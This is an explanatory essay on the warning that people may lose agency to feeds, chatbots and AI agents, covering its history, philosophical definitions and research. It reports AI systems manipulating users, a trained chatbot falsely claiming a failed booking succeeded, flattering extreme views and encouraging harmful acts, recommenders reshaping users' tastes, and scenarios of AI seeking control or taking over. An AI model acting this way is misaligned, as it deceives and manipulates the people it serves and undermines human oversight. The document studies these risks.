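# Loss of human agency to computer networks and algorithms: the arguments and the proposed responses

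## What the warning says and where it comes from

Since the nineteenth century, writers and scientists have warned in various forms that humans could lose their agency to computer networks and algorithms. Human agency is people's ability, alone or together, to form their own judgements and change outcomes by acting on them. Losing that ability is disempowerment, whether or not anyone feels it as a loss. The current warning is that the networks, feeds and artificial intelligence (AI) systems people have built may come to steer them, that people may notice too late to reverse it, and that the public and governments therefore need to act while action can still work.

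An ordinary morning illustrates the warning. A nurse wakes up and opens a video app. A recommender system, rather than an editor, chooses the first clip. This is software that selects and orders what each user sees. It uses her past behaviour to estimate how likely she is to finish, like or share each clip in a large pool, combines the estimates into a score for each clip, and puts the highest-scoring clip first. The company built the system to raise a measured quantity, called its optimisation target, which here is something close to viewing time. She then drives to work with a route planner, which compares the speed of traffic on the possible roads and picks the quickest way. She has relied on it for two years and could not sketch the route on paper.

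On her break she asks a chatbot whether she should take a job at another hospital. The chatbot is a language model, an AI system that answers in ordinary language. Its makers first train it to predict the next word in an enormous body of writing, then adjust it towards answers that people rate highly, so it is partly trained to win users' approval. In the evening she tells the same product to turn the job down and move her dental appointment. It is now working as an AI agent, which takes actions through software as well as answering questions.

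Nothing has gone wrong in this example. She arrived on time and could have overruled every suggestion. But the targets differ in how closely they match what she wants. A short drive is nearly all she wants from a route planner. Viewing time is much less closely related to what she would say she wants from her mornings if she thought about it. An answer about a job can please her without being good advice.

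### The argument in five premises

1. People hand perception, judgement and decisions to networked systems.
2. These systems pursue targets that differ from their users' considered interests, and can change people in pursuit of them.
3. Reliance and competition spread the arrangement and make it hard to undo.
4. People recognise the danger late.
5. Organised public pressure and government action can prevent the loss if they come in time.

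Hardly anyone disputes premise 1, and on its own it is harmless, since people have long relied on maps, doctors and newspapers. Premise 2 makes it a worry. A person's considered interests are what she would want after thinking the matter over with the facts available, and a system can raise its score without serving them. A recommender system can increase the nurse's viewing time by finding clips that suit her tastes or by shifting her tastes towards whatever holds her attention, and its score is the same either way. "Pursue" here means only that the training process keeps whatever raises the score, not that the software has wishes.

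Premise 3 explains why people would not stop using the systems. Skills fade when nobody uses them, and a newspaper or hospital that refuses the systems may lose ground to rivals that adopt them. Premises 4 and 5 are in tension. If people recognise the danger early, ordinary complaints, courts and elections may be enough and there is no special urgency, but if they recognise it very late, no campaign or law will help. The call to act now makes sense only if there is a period in between when the evidence is strong enough to persuade people and the arrangement can still be changed. Someone could also accept the first four premises and reject the last, which would leave a prediction without a recommendation.

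### Butler, Wiener and Weizenbaum

In June 1863 Samuel Butler, an English writer then raising sheep in New Zealand, published a letter in The Press, a Christchurch newspaper, under the name Cellarius. *Darwin Among the Machines* applied the new theory of evolution to clocks and steam engines and concluded that people were building their own successors. Butler thought machines would keep people as people keep horses and dogs, without cruelty, well fed and probably better off than before, because the machines would need them for repairs and reproduction. He wrote that more people were spending their lives tending machinery each day. He proposed destroying every machine at once, and added that if readers thought this impossible, their servitude had already begun.

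It is hard to know how seriously Butler meant this, and his test doesn't show that machines control us. Nobody could abolish farming today either, yet few would say that wheat rules over us. We can depend on something without being steered by it, so the modern argument needs a separate claim that machines steer us, which is premise 2. The letter's picture of people comfortably accepting their loss of agency survives this objection.

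The American mathematician Norbert Wiener came closer to supplying the missing part. He developed cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living beings, from his wartime work on anti-aircraft guns. The philosopher Terrell Ward Bynum collects Wiener's early warnings in *Norbert Wiener's Vision*. Wiener wrote in 1948 that the first industrial revolution had devalued the human arm and that the computer was bound to devalue the human brain. He thought the answer was a society built on values other than buying and selling, and he expected that to take planning and struggle. He also took the matter to union leaders, managers and policy makers, an early example of premise 5 in practice.

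Wiener described the machinery more exactly in his later book, *God and Golem, Inc.* He defined a learning system as one that turns incoming messages into outgoing ones by some rule, and adjusts that rule to score better on a "criterion of merit", which is effectively an optimisation target. His example was a checkers program by Arthur Samuel of IBM, which improved with experience. A game-playing machine of this kind gives every legal move a figure of merit, based on such things as pieces kept and squares commanded, and plays the move with the highest figure. Wiener then asked whether a creator can play a real game, one he might lose, against his own creature. He thought this was a serious question for machines that learn. In a 1960 paper he raised the issue of timing, which became premise 4.

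Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, objected on different grounds. In the 1960s he had written ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning the user's sentences into questions, and he was disturbed by how readily people confided in it. His book *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) argues that people ought not to give certain tasks to computers, even if computers can be made to perform them. He accepted handing over calculation, but he thought judgement draws on having lived a human life. Since no one knows how to make a computer wise, he argued, no one should give it work that calls for wisdom. For Weizenbaum, then, what premise 1 describes is already wrong, whatever the machine's target is and however good its answers are.

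### Harari and Hinton

The best-known recent version of this warning comes from the Israeli historian Yuval Noah Harari in *Nexus* (2024), a history of information networks. Harari argues that human power always comes from cooperation among large numbers of people. No one can know more than a few hundred others closely, so large groups hold together through shared stories about gods, nations, currencies and companies. Until now, people made all the stories and all the decisions. A printing press only copied what its owner gave it, but computers can produce new ideas and make decisions, so Harari counts them as new members of the network rather than tools. They already help decide who gets a mortgage, a job or a prison sentence. He fears that a network of algorithms will come to manage people's lives and that people will no longer be able to understand it, let alone stop it.

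Language makes this possible without force. *Yuval Noah Harari argues that AI has hacked the operating system*, an essay in The Economist, says that older fears had machines killing or enslaving people by physical means, whereas a machine that commands language can influence what holds a civilisation together. In *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, an interview with Nathan Gardels of the magazine Noema, Harari described millions of AI agents at work in banks, companies, universities and armies, rather than one giant computer. He thinks dictators are especially vulnerable, because whoever learns to manipulate one suspicious ruler controls the whole state. Democracies spread decisions out and can correct their mistakes through institutions such as elections, courts and a free press.

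In *Artificial Intelligence*, a short essay for the bookseller Barnes & Noble, Harari also suggests why people have been slow to see the danger. Everyone could picture nuclear war, he writes, but AI brings hundreds of possible dangers, many of them hard to imagine. He says people have approached AI like a learner driver who is taught about the accelerator before the brakes. He proposes cooperation, above all between countries, but says it is collapsing just when people need it.

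Barcelona City Council's review of *Nexus* objects that Harari credits AI with an agency and intent it does not have, because AI depends on goals that people set and is useless without something to maximise. It adds that the world has contained nuclear weapons for nearly eight decades and should manage AI too. The first point weakens Harari's language about agents and overlords more than it weakens the five premises. Premise 2 requires only that the target differ from the user's considered interests, and a company can set a target that does. The nuclear comparison is more relevant because it bears on whether governments can act in time. Harari answers that one vivid threat is easier to organise against than hundreds of vague ones. That is plausible, but it explains why the task is harder without showing that governments will fail. His case also depends on how strongly machine-written language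 influences people, which has to be settled by experiments rather than history.

Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023, won a Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, the technique behind today's language models. MIT Sloan reported his argument that sooner or later someone will give AI systems the ability to set their own subgoals, the intermediate aims that serve a larger one. Gaining more control helps with almost any goal, he argued, so a capable system will find that subgoal. He also said that such systems have learned how people manipulate one another from every novel and everything Machiavelli wrote. In his view, if they become much more intelligent than people, the people they manipulate will not realise what is happening, and a system that cannot act directly could still get people to act for it. In a later interview clip that Storyboard18 reported, he said that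 AI would also become better than people at emotional manipulation, and that anyone who debated with it would lose.

The argument is conditional at each step, but its five premises do not include the largest condition, an intelligence far above the human level. A recommender system can shift someone's tastes without being clever. Hinton extends premises 2 and 4 by arguing that the influence gets stronger and harder to see if the systems keep improving.

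Hinton addresses his demands to governments. Fortune (2023) put him at the top of a list of hundreds of experts who called for urgent regulation, although the one sentence they signed asks only that the risk of extinction from AI be a global priority. He also wanted governments to promise not to build battlefield robots. On the One Decision podcast episode *The AI Threat No One Knows How to Stop*, he said he saw no chance that governments would halt the technology and that the only hope was to make a superintelligent AI benevolent. The newsletter article *Geoffrey Hinton's Warning* quotes him comparing progress to a car's accelerator and regulation to its steering wheel, and complaining that competition between companies currently determines what these systems will value. Companies that resist regulation are unlikely to ask for it on the public's behalf, so the argument relies on citizens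 to put political pressure on governments that do nothing.

### How it differs from a sudden takeover

In the sudden-takeover scenario, an AI system far more capable than people develops its own goals and quickly seizes control against their will. The argument in the five premises depends on neither such goals nor a seizure. Existing kinds of software could be enough, with companies and states setting the targets and users agreeing to every step. Researchers call a broader version of this idea gradual disempowerment. The best-known advocates do not separate the two scenarios. Harari calls a robot uprising unlikely and a distraction, yet he also writes of technologies that may enslave or annihilate us. Hinton told Zhao (2025) that people misusing AI is the more urgent problem, but that he had wanted to explain the risk of an AI that no longer needs people and "may just take over". The two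 scenarios overlap where a system uses persuasion to gain control. Otherwise they need separate evidence, and a person can believe either one without the other.

### Why the warning spread in 2026

Both reached a mass audience in 2026. The Straits Times article *Are we losing control of AI?* traced the alarm to a July cyberattack by OpenAI's agents and to Jacob Coxon, a former OpenAI researcher who had since resigned from Anthropic, another leading AI company. On 8 September he accused both firms of gambling with people's lives, and by 14 September his posts had more than 170 million views. AI company staff had already petitioned for a way to slow development. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in an essay for a slower pace so that safety work could catch up. Two days later President Trump rejected the idea of new guardrails, and the question of whether governments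 would act in time moved from books and podcasts into a public dispute between a president and the head of an AI company.

Sceptics replied that executives talk of doom to advertise how powerful their products are, or to obtain rules that suit large firms. Others complained, according to The Straits Times, that far-off existential fears distract from bias, misinformation and damage to mental health. That complaint applies to the takeover scenario, and the harms it lists are much closer to premises 1 and 2. Most of the year's alarm was about agents escaping control and about extinction. The alarm introduced many people to the slower argument, but a break-in by software agents does not show that a feed or a chatbot weakens anyone's judgement.

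## Human agency and what counts as losing it

The usual philosophical definition of agency is too broad to settle whether a feed or a chatbot takes it away. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* entry traces the standard account to Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson. On this account, an agent is a being that can act intentionally, which normally means acting for a reason. Someone who turns on a light and unknowingly alerts a burglar has acted, because she meant to turn on the light. The nurse with the video app keeps her agency by that standard, because she wants the next clip and swipes believing that this will bring it. A prisoner who chooses which end of his cell to sit in is also an agent in this sense.

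In this warning, agency means both judging for oneself and changing outcomes. *Freedom, Agency, and Information Technology*, a chapter in a philosophical book on algorithms, makes nearly the same distinction. It uses "cognitive agency" for control over one's own beliefs and values, and "practical agency" for deciding, planning and carrying plans out. Someone can lose either and keep the other, so evidence that people have stopped thinking for themselves is not evidence that their decisions no longer change outcomes.

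### Autonomy, power and domination

Autonomy is deciding by one's own values. Harry Frankfurt's 1971 account of what sets persons apart from other agents helps explain this. People have desires about their desires. A man who craves a drink may wish that he didn't, and if he drinks anyway, he acts intentionally but on a desire he rejects. The chapter's definition of autonomy requires more than agreement between a person's desires. The person must also be competent, have authentic beliefs and values, and live in social surroundings that support her in governing herself.

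Power is the ability to affect outcomes. The chapter gives the example of a voter in a wheelchair whose polling station has stairs but no ramp and offers no other way to vote. No law forbids her to vote and she has made up her mind, but she cannot carry out her decision.

Domination is harder to spot because it can exist without any interference. The idea comes from the republican tradition in philosophy, which treats freedom as independence from arbitrary power. Its best-known modern defender is Philip Pettit. *Friendly AI will still be our master* (Sparrow, 2023) gives Pettit's definition, which is that one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere arbitrarily in choices open to the other. Interference is arbitrary when the stronger party need not consider the interests or opinions of the people it affects. The standard example is a slave whose kind master never interferes.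 The master could start at any time, so a prudent slave takes care not to annoy him. There can also be interference without domination. *Digital Domination* (Hamilton, 2025) illustrates this with Pettit's case of an alcoholic who is grateful to someone for locking the drinks cupboard.

A person can have some of these things without the others. The Russian oligarchs who grew rich after the Soviet Union collapsed bought football clubs and enormous yachts. They had plenty of power and knew what they wanted, but their safety depended on the regime's favour. Mikhail Khodorkovsky, whose company controlled a sizable share of Russia's oil, fell out with the government and spent nearly a decade in prison.

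Each of the three notions requires different evidence. Showing a loss of autonomy requires evidence that feeds or chatbots change how people judge. Showing a loss of power requires evidence that people's decisions stop making a difference, while showing domination requires neither. Hamilton argues that advertising and social media algorithms already make users unfree, because the companies behind them can influence users who have almost no means of holding them to account. In one of his cases, a man shopping for an engagement ring uses a private browser window so that targeted advertisements on other devices won't spoil the surprise. He has already changed his behaviour, even though nobody has interfered with him.

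This makes domination easy to prove, perhaps too easy. Anyone who defines freedom as non-interference can reply that an unused power takes no freedom away. For the five premises, it seems best to treat domination as exposure to a loss of agency rather than as the loss itself. If a company could shift a user's opinions but hasn't, her judgement is intact, though only for as long as the company holds back. Pettit would disagree, because he considers the exposure itself a form of unfreedom.

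### Disempowerment in a single conversation

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, needed a definition they could apply to transcripts of people talking to a chatbot. A single transcript shows little of a person's wider circumstances, so they asked how well she sees, judges and acts within whatever situation she is in. On their definition a person suffers situational disempowerment to the extent that:

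1. her beliefs about reality are inaccurate;
2. her value judgements are not authentic to her values;
3. her actions do not fit her values.

A conversation disempowers a person to the extent that it moves her in any of these directions. In the paper, "values" means lasting principles that guide a person across many situations, not passing preferences.

Their example is a citizen deciding whether to support a local development that would clear a forest. A chatbot might lead her to believe that the site is degraded scrubland when endangered species live there, so that she applies her own values to a false belief. Or she might know what the forest is and believe that it matters, but come to accept during the conversation, without noticing, that economic needs should override the environment. She would then have the facts right, but the judgement would no longer be hers. Or she might keep both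 the facts and her own judgement, but run short of time and ask the chatbot to draft her public comment. If the draft misstates her position, her action fails to express what she thinks. A chatbot would also disempower her if it talked her into protecting the forest against her own values.

The definition concerns outcomes rather than abilities. After sending the bad comment, the citizen can still write a good one, so a single case is not yet the loss that the five premises describe. Sharma and colleagues connect such cases to that loss through repetition. They argue that someone who keeps acting on distorted beliefs ends up in circumstances that reflect the distortions, and may unknowingly drift away from the life she would have valued. They compare this to people who lose themselves for decades in a relationship. Single transcripts cannot test this conjecture because it concerns what happens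 over years.

### Four hard cases

A sailor who once steered by the stars now uses GPS and has forgotten how to navigate without it. Sharma and colleagues do not count this as disempowerment, because she still knows where she is and gets where she wants to go. For them, a lost skill matters only if a person needs it to see the world accurately, to sense what matters to her, or to act on her values. That seems right but incomplete, because it leaves out what happens if the signal fails or the satellites' operator alters it. Some skills let people check and correct a system as well as do without it. If the sailor can no longer take her position from the stars, she may not notice that the GPS is wrong until she runs aground.

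A patient takes the pills her doctor prescribes without understanding any of the chemistry. She defers to the doctor on the means, but getting well is still her own goal. She can ask for a second opinion, and the doctor answers to a professional body and to the courts. Sharma and colleagues count deference as disempowerment only when it leads to false beliefs, borrowed value judgements or actions that don't fit the person's values. The doctor would cross that line by deciding for the patient whether a few more months of life are worth a painful treatment. The nurse's question about the job at another hospital involves both means and values. A chatbot can compare the salaries for her, but it can't look up whether she wants a different life.

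Suppose a feed has shaped a man's tastes for three years and he is happy with them. He gets what he wants, and he wants to want it, so he passes Frankfurt's test. The definition in *Who's in Charge?* gives no clear answer, because it compares a person's judgements with his values, and the feed may have changed his values too. *Freedom, Agency, and Information Technology* describes a parallel case, in which someone grew up in an insular religious community with little outside information and as an adult has the money to leave but does not want to. The paper argues that she lacks freedom in an important sense, because her upbringing narrowed what she could imagine choosing. It adds that the case is hypothetical and justifies no verdict on real people.

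Their caution is sensible. People usually get their tastes from parents, schools and neighbours, so an outside origin does not by itself show a loss of agency. The way the feed shaped the man's tastes could still count against it. It matters whether he would keep those tastes if he understood how he got them, and whether he still comes across enough other things to revise them. Researchers could look for evidence on both points, but his contentment does not settle either one.

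A well-informed citizen votes by her own values in an election that changes nothing, because the officials she elects no longer decide anything. She is not situationally disempowered as Sharma and colleagues use the term, since they explicitly exclude cases where a person sees, judges and acts well but her actions don't have the intended effect. She has still lost power, because although hardly any voter in a large country can decide an election alone, she used to share in the electorate's collective power to change policy by voting differently. The whole electorate has lost that power, so nobody could find the loss by reading one citizen's conversations.

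### From one person to humanity

In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales defines terms for losses on this larger scale. He distinguishes power-over, the ability to get people to do things they would not otherwise do, from power-to, the capacity to do a broad range of things. An honourable basketball coach has power over the team but doesn't disempower the players, because they consent to it and benefit from it. Bales calls illegitimate power-over "domination". "Incapacitation" means losing the capacity to build a flourishing life, with food and shelter, social ties and some meaning. "Disenfranchisement" means that humanity as a species loses its influence over the decisions that shape civilisation.

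People could be comfortable and disenfranchised at once. In Bales's most extreme example, humans keep a flourishing Earth while AI systems use the rest of the Milky Way for a civilisation in which humans have no say. He leaves it somewhat open whether to call that disempowerment. Under his definition, humanity would not be disenfranchised if a single human dictator decided everything, because a human would still be deciding. The same would be true if five company heads set every important target, even though nearly everyone else would have no say. The warning is about people in general, so the definition also needs to account for how many of them have a say.

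Bales also finds a gap in the argument that if AI gains power, people must lose it. This is true of domination, where one side's gain is the other's loss, but not of power-to. A researcher who cures cancer becomes richer and also enables other people to do more. More capable AI therefore doesn't imply weaker people without some further reason, such as competition for scarce resources. Bales assumes for the sake of argument that AI systems will seek power, and concludes that the most radical outcomes depend on very strong claims about their abilities and goals, which he considers speculative.

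The slower warning does not depend on those claims. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. This excludes anything that would happen anyway, such as the sunrise. So people can lose control without any machine gaining it. If courts receive large amounts of AI-generated fake evidence, judges become less able to reach sound verdicts, even though no AI system has taken over a courtroom. Chin and colleagues insist on asking who has control and at what level, because a person or group can lose control over one matter and keep it over larger ones.

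Having little influence now is also different from having lost the means to regain it. In 1890 almost no country let women vote in national elections. Women won the vote because they could still meet, publish, protest and refuse to cooperate. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) call human disempowerment permanent only when humanity has lost both meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term course and every realistic way of restoring it. They note that this could happen amid material prosperity. A country that has little say over AI companies today, but has working courts, rival suppliers and people who can still do the work themselves, may be in a better position than one with full legal authority over a system it cannot replace.

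### Machines or their owners

When users lose agency, the owners of the software may gain it. Shoshana Zuboff, a social psychologist at Harvard Business School, made the best-known case for this view in *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019). She argued that companies such as Google and Facebook record far more of people's behaviour than their services need, use the surplus to predict what people will do, and sell the predictions to business customers. More certain predictions sell for more, so the companies also profit from nudging people towards the behaviour they have predicted. Zuboff sees the software as an instrument its owners use to exercise power.

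Hamilton attributes the power to both the algorithms and the companies that develop them. He also reports an objection from Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram, who argue that algorithms have no will and so cannot dominate anyone. They think government by software might even reduce domination, because it removes officials' discretion and the effects of their moods, hunger and pride. But they add that if a bank uses an algorithm to decide on loans, customers must be able to challenge the decisions. Otherwise, the algorithm may only pass on the will of the people who built it.

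*The Technology of Outrage* (2024) describes a bank where the computer refuses a loan and the loan officer tells the customer there is nothing she can do. She only announces decisions, and the customer has nobody to appeal to. The authors conclude that power has passed to a program that no one can punish. Zuboff's readers might answer that it has passed to the bank's managers, who chose the program and can replace it. That answer would be right for this bank, and for a video feed whose owner can change what it maximises.

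The view that the system itself gains control is a forecast about what happens when its owners can no longer control it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes a state in which AI systems draft and interpret the laws, and the rules come to suit machines better than human readers. People in that state start to treat human decisions as a source of delay or a security risk, and remove them. No official holds the power that citizens have lost. Sparrow argues that a future AI far more intelligent than people would dominate them even if it were entirely benevolent, because they could not resist it if it changed its mind. Pettit's test for non-arbitrary power is whether the people affected can effectively contest it. In *Super-AI*, Luck disputes Sparrow's conclusion. He says that if such an AI sought to give people as much freedom as possible, while keeping the ability to interfere for the right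 reasons, its rule might still be bad, but not because people had lost freedom. His reply relies on the AI's good character rather than on people's ability to contest its power. It doesn't justify the power of any existing company, since none is that benevolent.

Premises 1 and 2 mean different things under the two views. If owners gain the control, premise 1 describes people handing decisions to companies and public agencies through software, and the mismatch in premise 2 is someone's choice. A company has its feed maximise viewing time because viewing time earns money, but it could choose a different target, or a law could require one. If the system gains the control, premise 1 must include the owners, because executives and ministers also hand over decisions they can't take back. Premise 2 then requires a target that nobody can readily change, either because the software has acquired aims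 its makers did not intend or because competition ruins any owner who changes it. Today's feeds and loan programs fit the owners' view much better. Control is most likely to pass from owners to the system through competition, which can make changing a target commercially impossible even when it is legal.

### When delegation becomes loss

A good objection to the whole warning is that delegation extends agency. A manager with a competent assistant achieves more of what she wants, and so does a nurse whose AI agent moves her dental appointment while she works. If control means setting goals and achieving them, handing over the work can increase it. Sienicki and Sienicki accept that delegation alone does not establish a loss of agency, because people may keep effective decision rights, alternatives, and institutions that can revise the arrangement.

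Delegating differs from losing agency in that the person who delegates keeps authority over what happens. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) makes this precise by defining a mandate as an authorisation that is in force, that the person can revoke, and from which the AI agent's behaviour on her behalf originates. Without a mandate, the agent counts as autonomous, wherever its goals came from. Owning the system or being able to switch it off does not amount to a mandate. Someone who can only shut down the software that runs a hospital's pharmacy, for example, must either accept whatever it does or go without a pharmacy.

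Approving the result at the end may not be enough either. *When History Overrides Intent* (2026), a paper on conversations with language models, argues that a user can have the final choice over something an AI system has produced without controlling the action the system carries out. The paper looks instead at whether she can revise an earlier instruction and keep authority over its execution. If the agent wrote a letter declining the job based on something the nurse said in a bad mood last month, and she skims it between patients before clicking "send", her click adds very little to her control.

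Delegation therefore leaves agency intact when the goal is the person's own, she can notice when the result departs from it, and she can change or cancel the arrangement without undue hardship. The dental appointment meets all three conditions. A feed that determines how she spends her mornings meets the last one, since she can delete the app, but she never set its goal. Institutions tend to have the most trouble with the last condition. A hospital's contract may let it drop its scheduling system with a month's notice, but if the staff who used to draw up the rotas have retired, the hospital can no longer do the work itself.

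## Manipulation by systems that have no intentions

According to premise 2, a networked system can change people to meet its target. Critics of feeds and chatbots often call this manipulation, a word that usually describes one person scheming to use another. Software doesn't scheme in that sense, so these critics need a definition of manipulation that could apply to software, and an explanation of how software could come to manipulate people when nobody designed it to.

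### Persuasion, coercion, nudging and manipulation

Suppose a recruiter wants the nurse to move to another hospital. If he shows her the salary and the rota, he is persuading her, because he offers reasons she can check and weigh. If he says that unless she signs he will call in a loan she can't repay, he is coercing her, because he leaves her only one acceptable option. If the new hospital enrols her in its pension scheme unless she opts out, it is nudging her, because it changes how a choice is presented without removing any options. The recruiter is manipulating her if he works out from her posts when she finishes her night shifts and rings only then, because exhausted people agree more readily, while pretending that the timing is chance.

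Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, would count the late phone call as manipulation. They define manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how she makes them. The influence is covert if she isn't aware of it and could not easily become aware of it by trying. Lying is one way to manipulate someone, but the recruiter need not say anything false. Susser and colleagues think information technology suits this kind of influence because it records people's weaknesses and can adjust what each person sees as she looks at it. They cite an Australian newspaper's 2017 report on internal Facebook documents about detecting when teenagers felt stressed, defeated or useless. Facebook said it had never used this to target advertisements, but did not deny that it could.

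On this definition some nudges are manipulative. A nutrition label isn't, because it helps people think, but a cafeteria manager who puts the salad at eye level may be manipulating customers, because the placement influences them without their awareness. Defenders of nudges reply that something has to go at eye level. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) counters with the example of a crowded underground train. Passengers can't help bumping into one another, but that doesn't excuse a man who deliberately bumps a rival for a job out of the door just as it closes.

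Hiddenness doesn't fully define manipulation, because a teenager who nags for a new phone hides nothing and most people would still call it manipulation. Some philosophers say instead that manipulation bypasses reason. Taken literally, this definition covers little beyond hypnosis and subliminal advertising as people popularly imagine them. If bypassing reason means any influence that isn't rational, it would also include gruesome warnings about smoking and smart clothes at a job interview. Other philosophers treat manipulation as trickery that leads someone into a false belief or an unwarranted emotion, as when Iago makes Othello jealous. Nagging tricks nobody, though, so a third group defines manipulation as pressure that falls short of coercion, such as a doctor letting a patient see how upset he will be if she refuses a drug. Pressure doesn't explain Iago's case, so some philosophers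 count either trickery or pressure as manipulation, and others doubt that any definition will cover every case.

The five premises don't need a perfect definition of manipulation. A workable one is influence that bypasses or exploits a person's judgement, which covers both Iago and the nagging teenager but excludes honest argument. A person can also be manipulated without losing her agency. Someone who buys an overpriced mattress after a clever sales pitch can still run her life. *Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply to Susser and colleagues, argues that a person can be manipulated while remaining fully autonomous, so anyone who claims that a technology takes away people's autonomy has to test that claim.

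### Can an algorithm manipulate anyone?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an algorithm that tries different content, notifications and layouts and keeps whichever version makes people buy more or stay longer. The algorithm could easily settle on a version we would call manipulative if a person had chosen it. Susser and colleagues define manipulation as intentional, so by their definition the algorithm could manipulate people only as someone's tool.

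That requirement may be too strict even for people. The philosopher Marcia Baron argues that a manipulator need only aim to get her way and be reckless about how she does it. Michael Klenk suggests that manipulators don't care whether their methods of influence reveal any reasons to do what they want. A feed fits Klenk's description closely, because its score doesn't depend on whether users had good reasons to keep watching. Baron's idea applies better to the company, which is reckless in much the way she describes if it releases software that keeps whatever works and never checks how those methods work.

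It makes little difference to the user which of them is right, since a clip that exploits her tiredness does so whether or not anyone intended it. Intention matters for assigning blame, and it may help predict what a system will do when someone blocks its usual methods. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) therefore keeps intent as one of four criteria, alongside incentive, covertness and harm.

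A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so raises its score in training. A feed scored on viewing time has an incentive to draw people into a long series, which they may finish only because they have already put in so many hours. A chatbot trained on people's ratings has an incentive to flatter them whenever they rate flattery above candour. Training may never find the behaviour that would raise the score, so an incentive does not prove manipulation. Manipulation can also arise without an incentive, because a language model can pick up manipulative habits by imitating the novels and web pages it learned from.

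Carroll and colleagues say a system has intent if one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects its objective. They do not claim that it has a mind, and they insist that its designers remain responsible. One possible test is to change how the system's actions affect people and see whether it switches to other actions that preserve its influence. But researchers do not agree on how to measure intent, and outsiders can rarely examine a commercial feed closely enough to try.

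Both cases are partly covert. The nurse knows that software picks her clips, but not whether it is changing her tastes. When a chatbot praises her plan to change jobs, she can see the praise, but she may mistake it for an assessment of the plan. It isn't clear how much she has to be unaware of before the influence counts as covert. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covertly steering someone towards an objective hidden from them. Under that definition, an ordinary feed is a borderline case, since most people know roughly that the company wants their attention.

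Harm is the hardest criterion to apply, because it requires a comparison with what would have happened otherwise. If the nurse turns down a good job after a chatbot flatters her, one can at least ask whether she would have taken it after an honest answer. With a feed, it isn't clear whether to compare it with a rival's feed, a feed that shows the newest clips first, or no feed at all. Some systems are also meant to influence people. Software that chooses the order of maths exercises, for example, is supposed to change what pupils believe about maths.

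In both cases, the incentive is fairly easy to establish and the influence is covert to some degree. Intent remains unproven, and harm depends on the facts of each case.

### How a reward for clicks can favour changing the user

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, made the best-known argument about the incentive in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. He argued that a feed built to maximise clicks gains by making its users more predictable, and suggested that the clicks of people with extreme political views are easier to predict. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024), which Russell co-wrote, extends the point to any system optimised to satisfy people's future preferences, since it will have an incentive to make those preferences easier to satisfy.

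In reinforcement learning, a method of training by trial and error, a system tries different actions, and training makes it more likely to repeat those that precede a high total score. For a feed, an action is a choice of clips, and the score might be the number of clicks. If the total covers many rounds, training also favors clips that get few clicks today but make the user click more next month. This can happen even if the software has no representation of the user's tastes, because the extra clicks raise the score.

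An example with invented figures shows when this is worthwhile. The nurse sees 100 clips a month, and the feed can either show her the varied clips she already likes or fill her screen with celebrity scandals. She finds the scandals dull at first, but after a month of them she has started to follow the people involved.

| Invented example: clicks per 100 clips | Month 1 | Month 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
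| Varied clips she already likes | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Celebrity scandals | 30 | 80 | 110 |

If the feed counts only the current month, it shows the varied clips, because they get 50 clicks and the scandals get 30. If it counts both months, it shows the scandals, which get 20 fewer clicks in the first month but 30 more in the second. The total does not measure the change in her tastes or whether she is glad of it.

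The result also depends on how easily people change. Suppose the scandals change her taste only with probability *p*, and the feed goes back to the varied clips if they fail. The expected total is then 30 + 80*p* + 50(1 − *p*), or 80 + 30*p*, which beats 100 only if *p* is above two thirds. Over three months, *p* needs to be above only one third, because the feed has more time to make up the early loss. The incentive is therefore strongest where people are easy to influence and the system counts results over a long period.

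*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) named the general phenomenon, in which a system causes a change in the data it receives. A feed can do this by changing what its users like. It can also do it by driving away people whose clicks are hard to predict, which improves its score without changing anyone's tastes. Such shifts can be welcome, as when a good collision warning in a car changes its own data by making crashes rarer.

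In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and colleagues tested the incentive on simulated users. They represented tastes as positions on a circle and made users choose less randomly in certain regions, so that a recommender could get more engagement by moving them there. A recommender trained to maximise engagement over the whole series of choices moved users far from their original tastes and bunched them together. It scored 7.49 for engagement, against 5.71 for a recommender that looked only at the next choice. When the researchers rated the same choices by users' original tastes, the first recommender scored about zero (−0.08) and the second scored 1.99.

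The researchers deliberately built a setting in which changing people's tastes would be rewarded, and they took their model of how tastes change from economic theory rather than from observed users. The simulation shows that ordinary training will produce a system that exploits this incentive if people's tastes are as easy to change as the model assumes, but it can't show that they are.

### Training a chatbot on its users' approval

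Chatbots learn from approval more directly than feeds do. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied the effects of training a chatbot on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from its users. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that Meta had already trained to behave safely, and had other language models play the users and supply the ratings. They trained the chatbot on the rated conversations, collected new conversations with the updated version, and repeated this until its ratings stopped rising.

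The experiments covered four kinds of conversation. When users wanted support for drug use, theft or violence, the chatbot learned to encourage them. When a booking tool failed and users disliked hearing about it, the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had gone through, or to question whether the trip was a good idea. When users asked whether to try something harmful, it learned to leave out the risks. In political conversations, it learned to agree strongly with whatever the user believed, however extreme.

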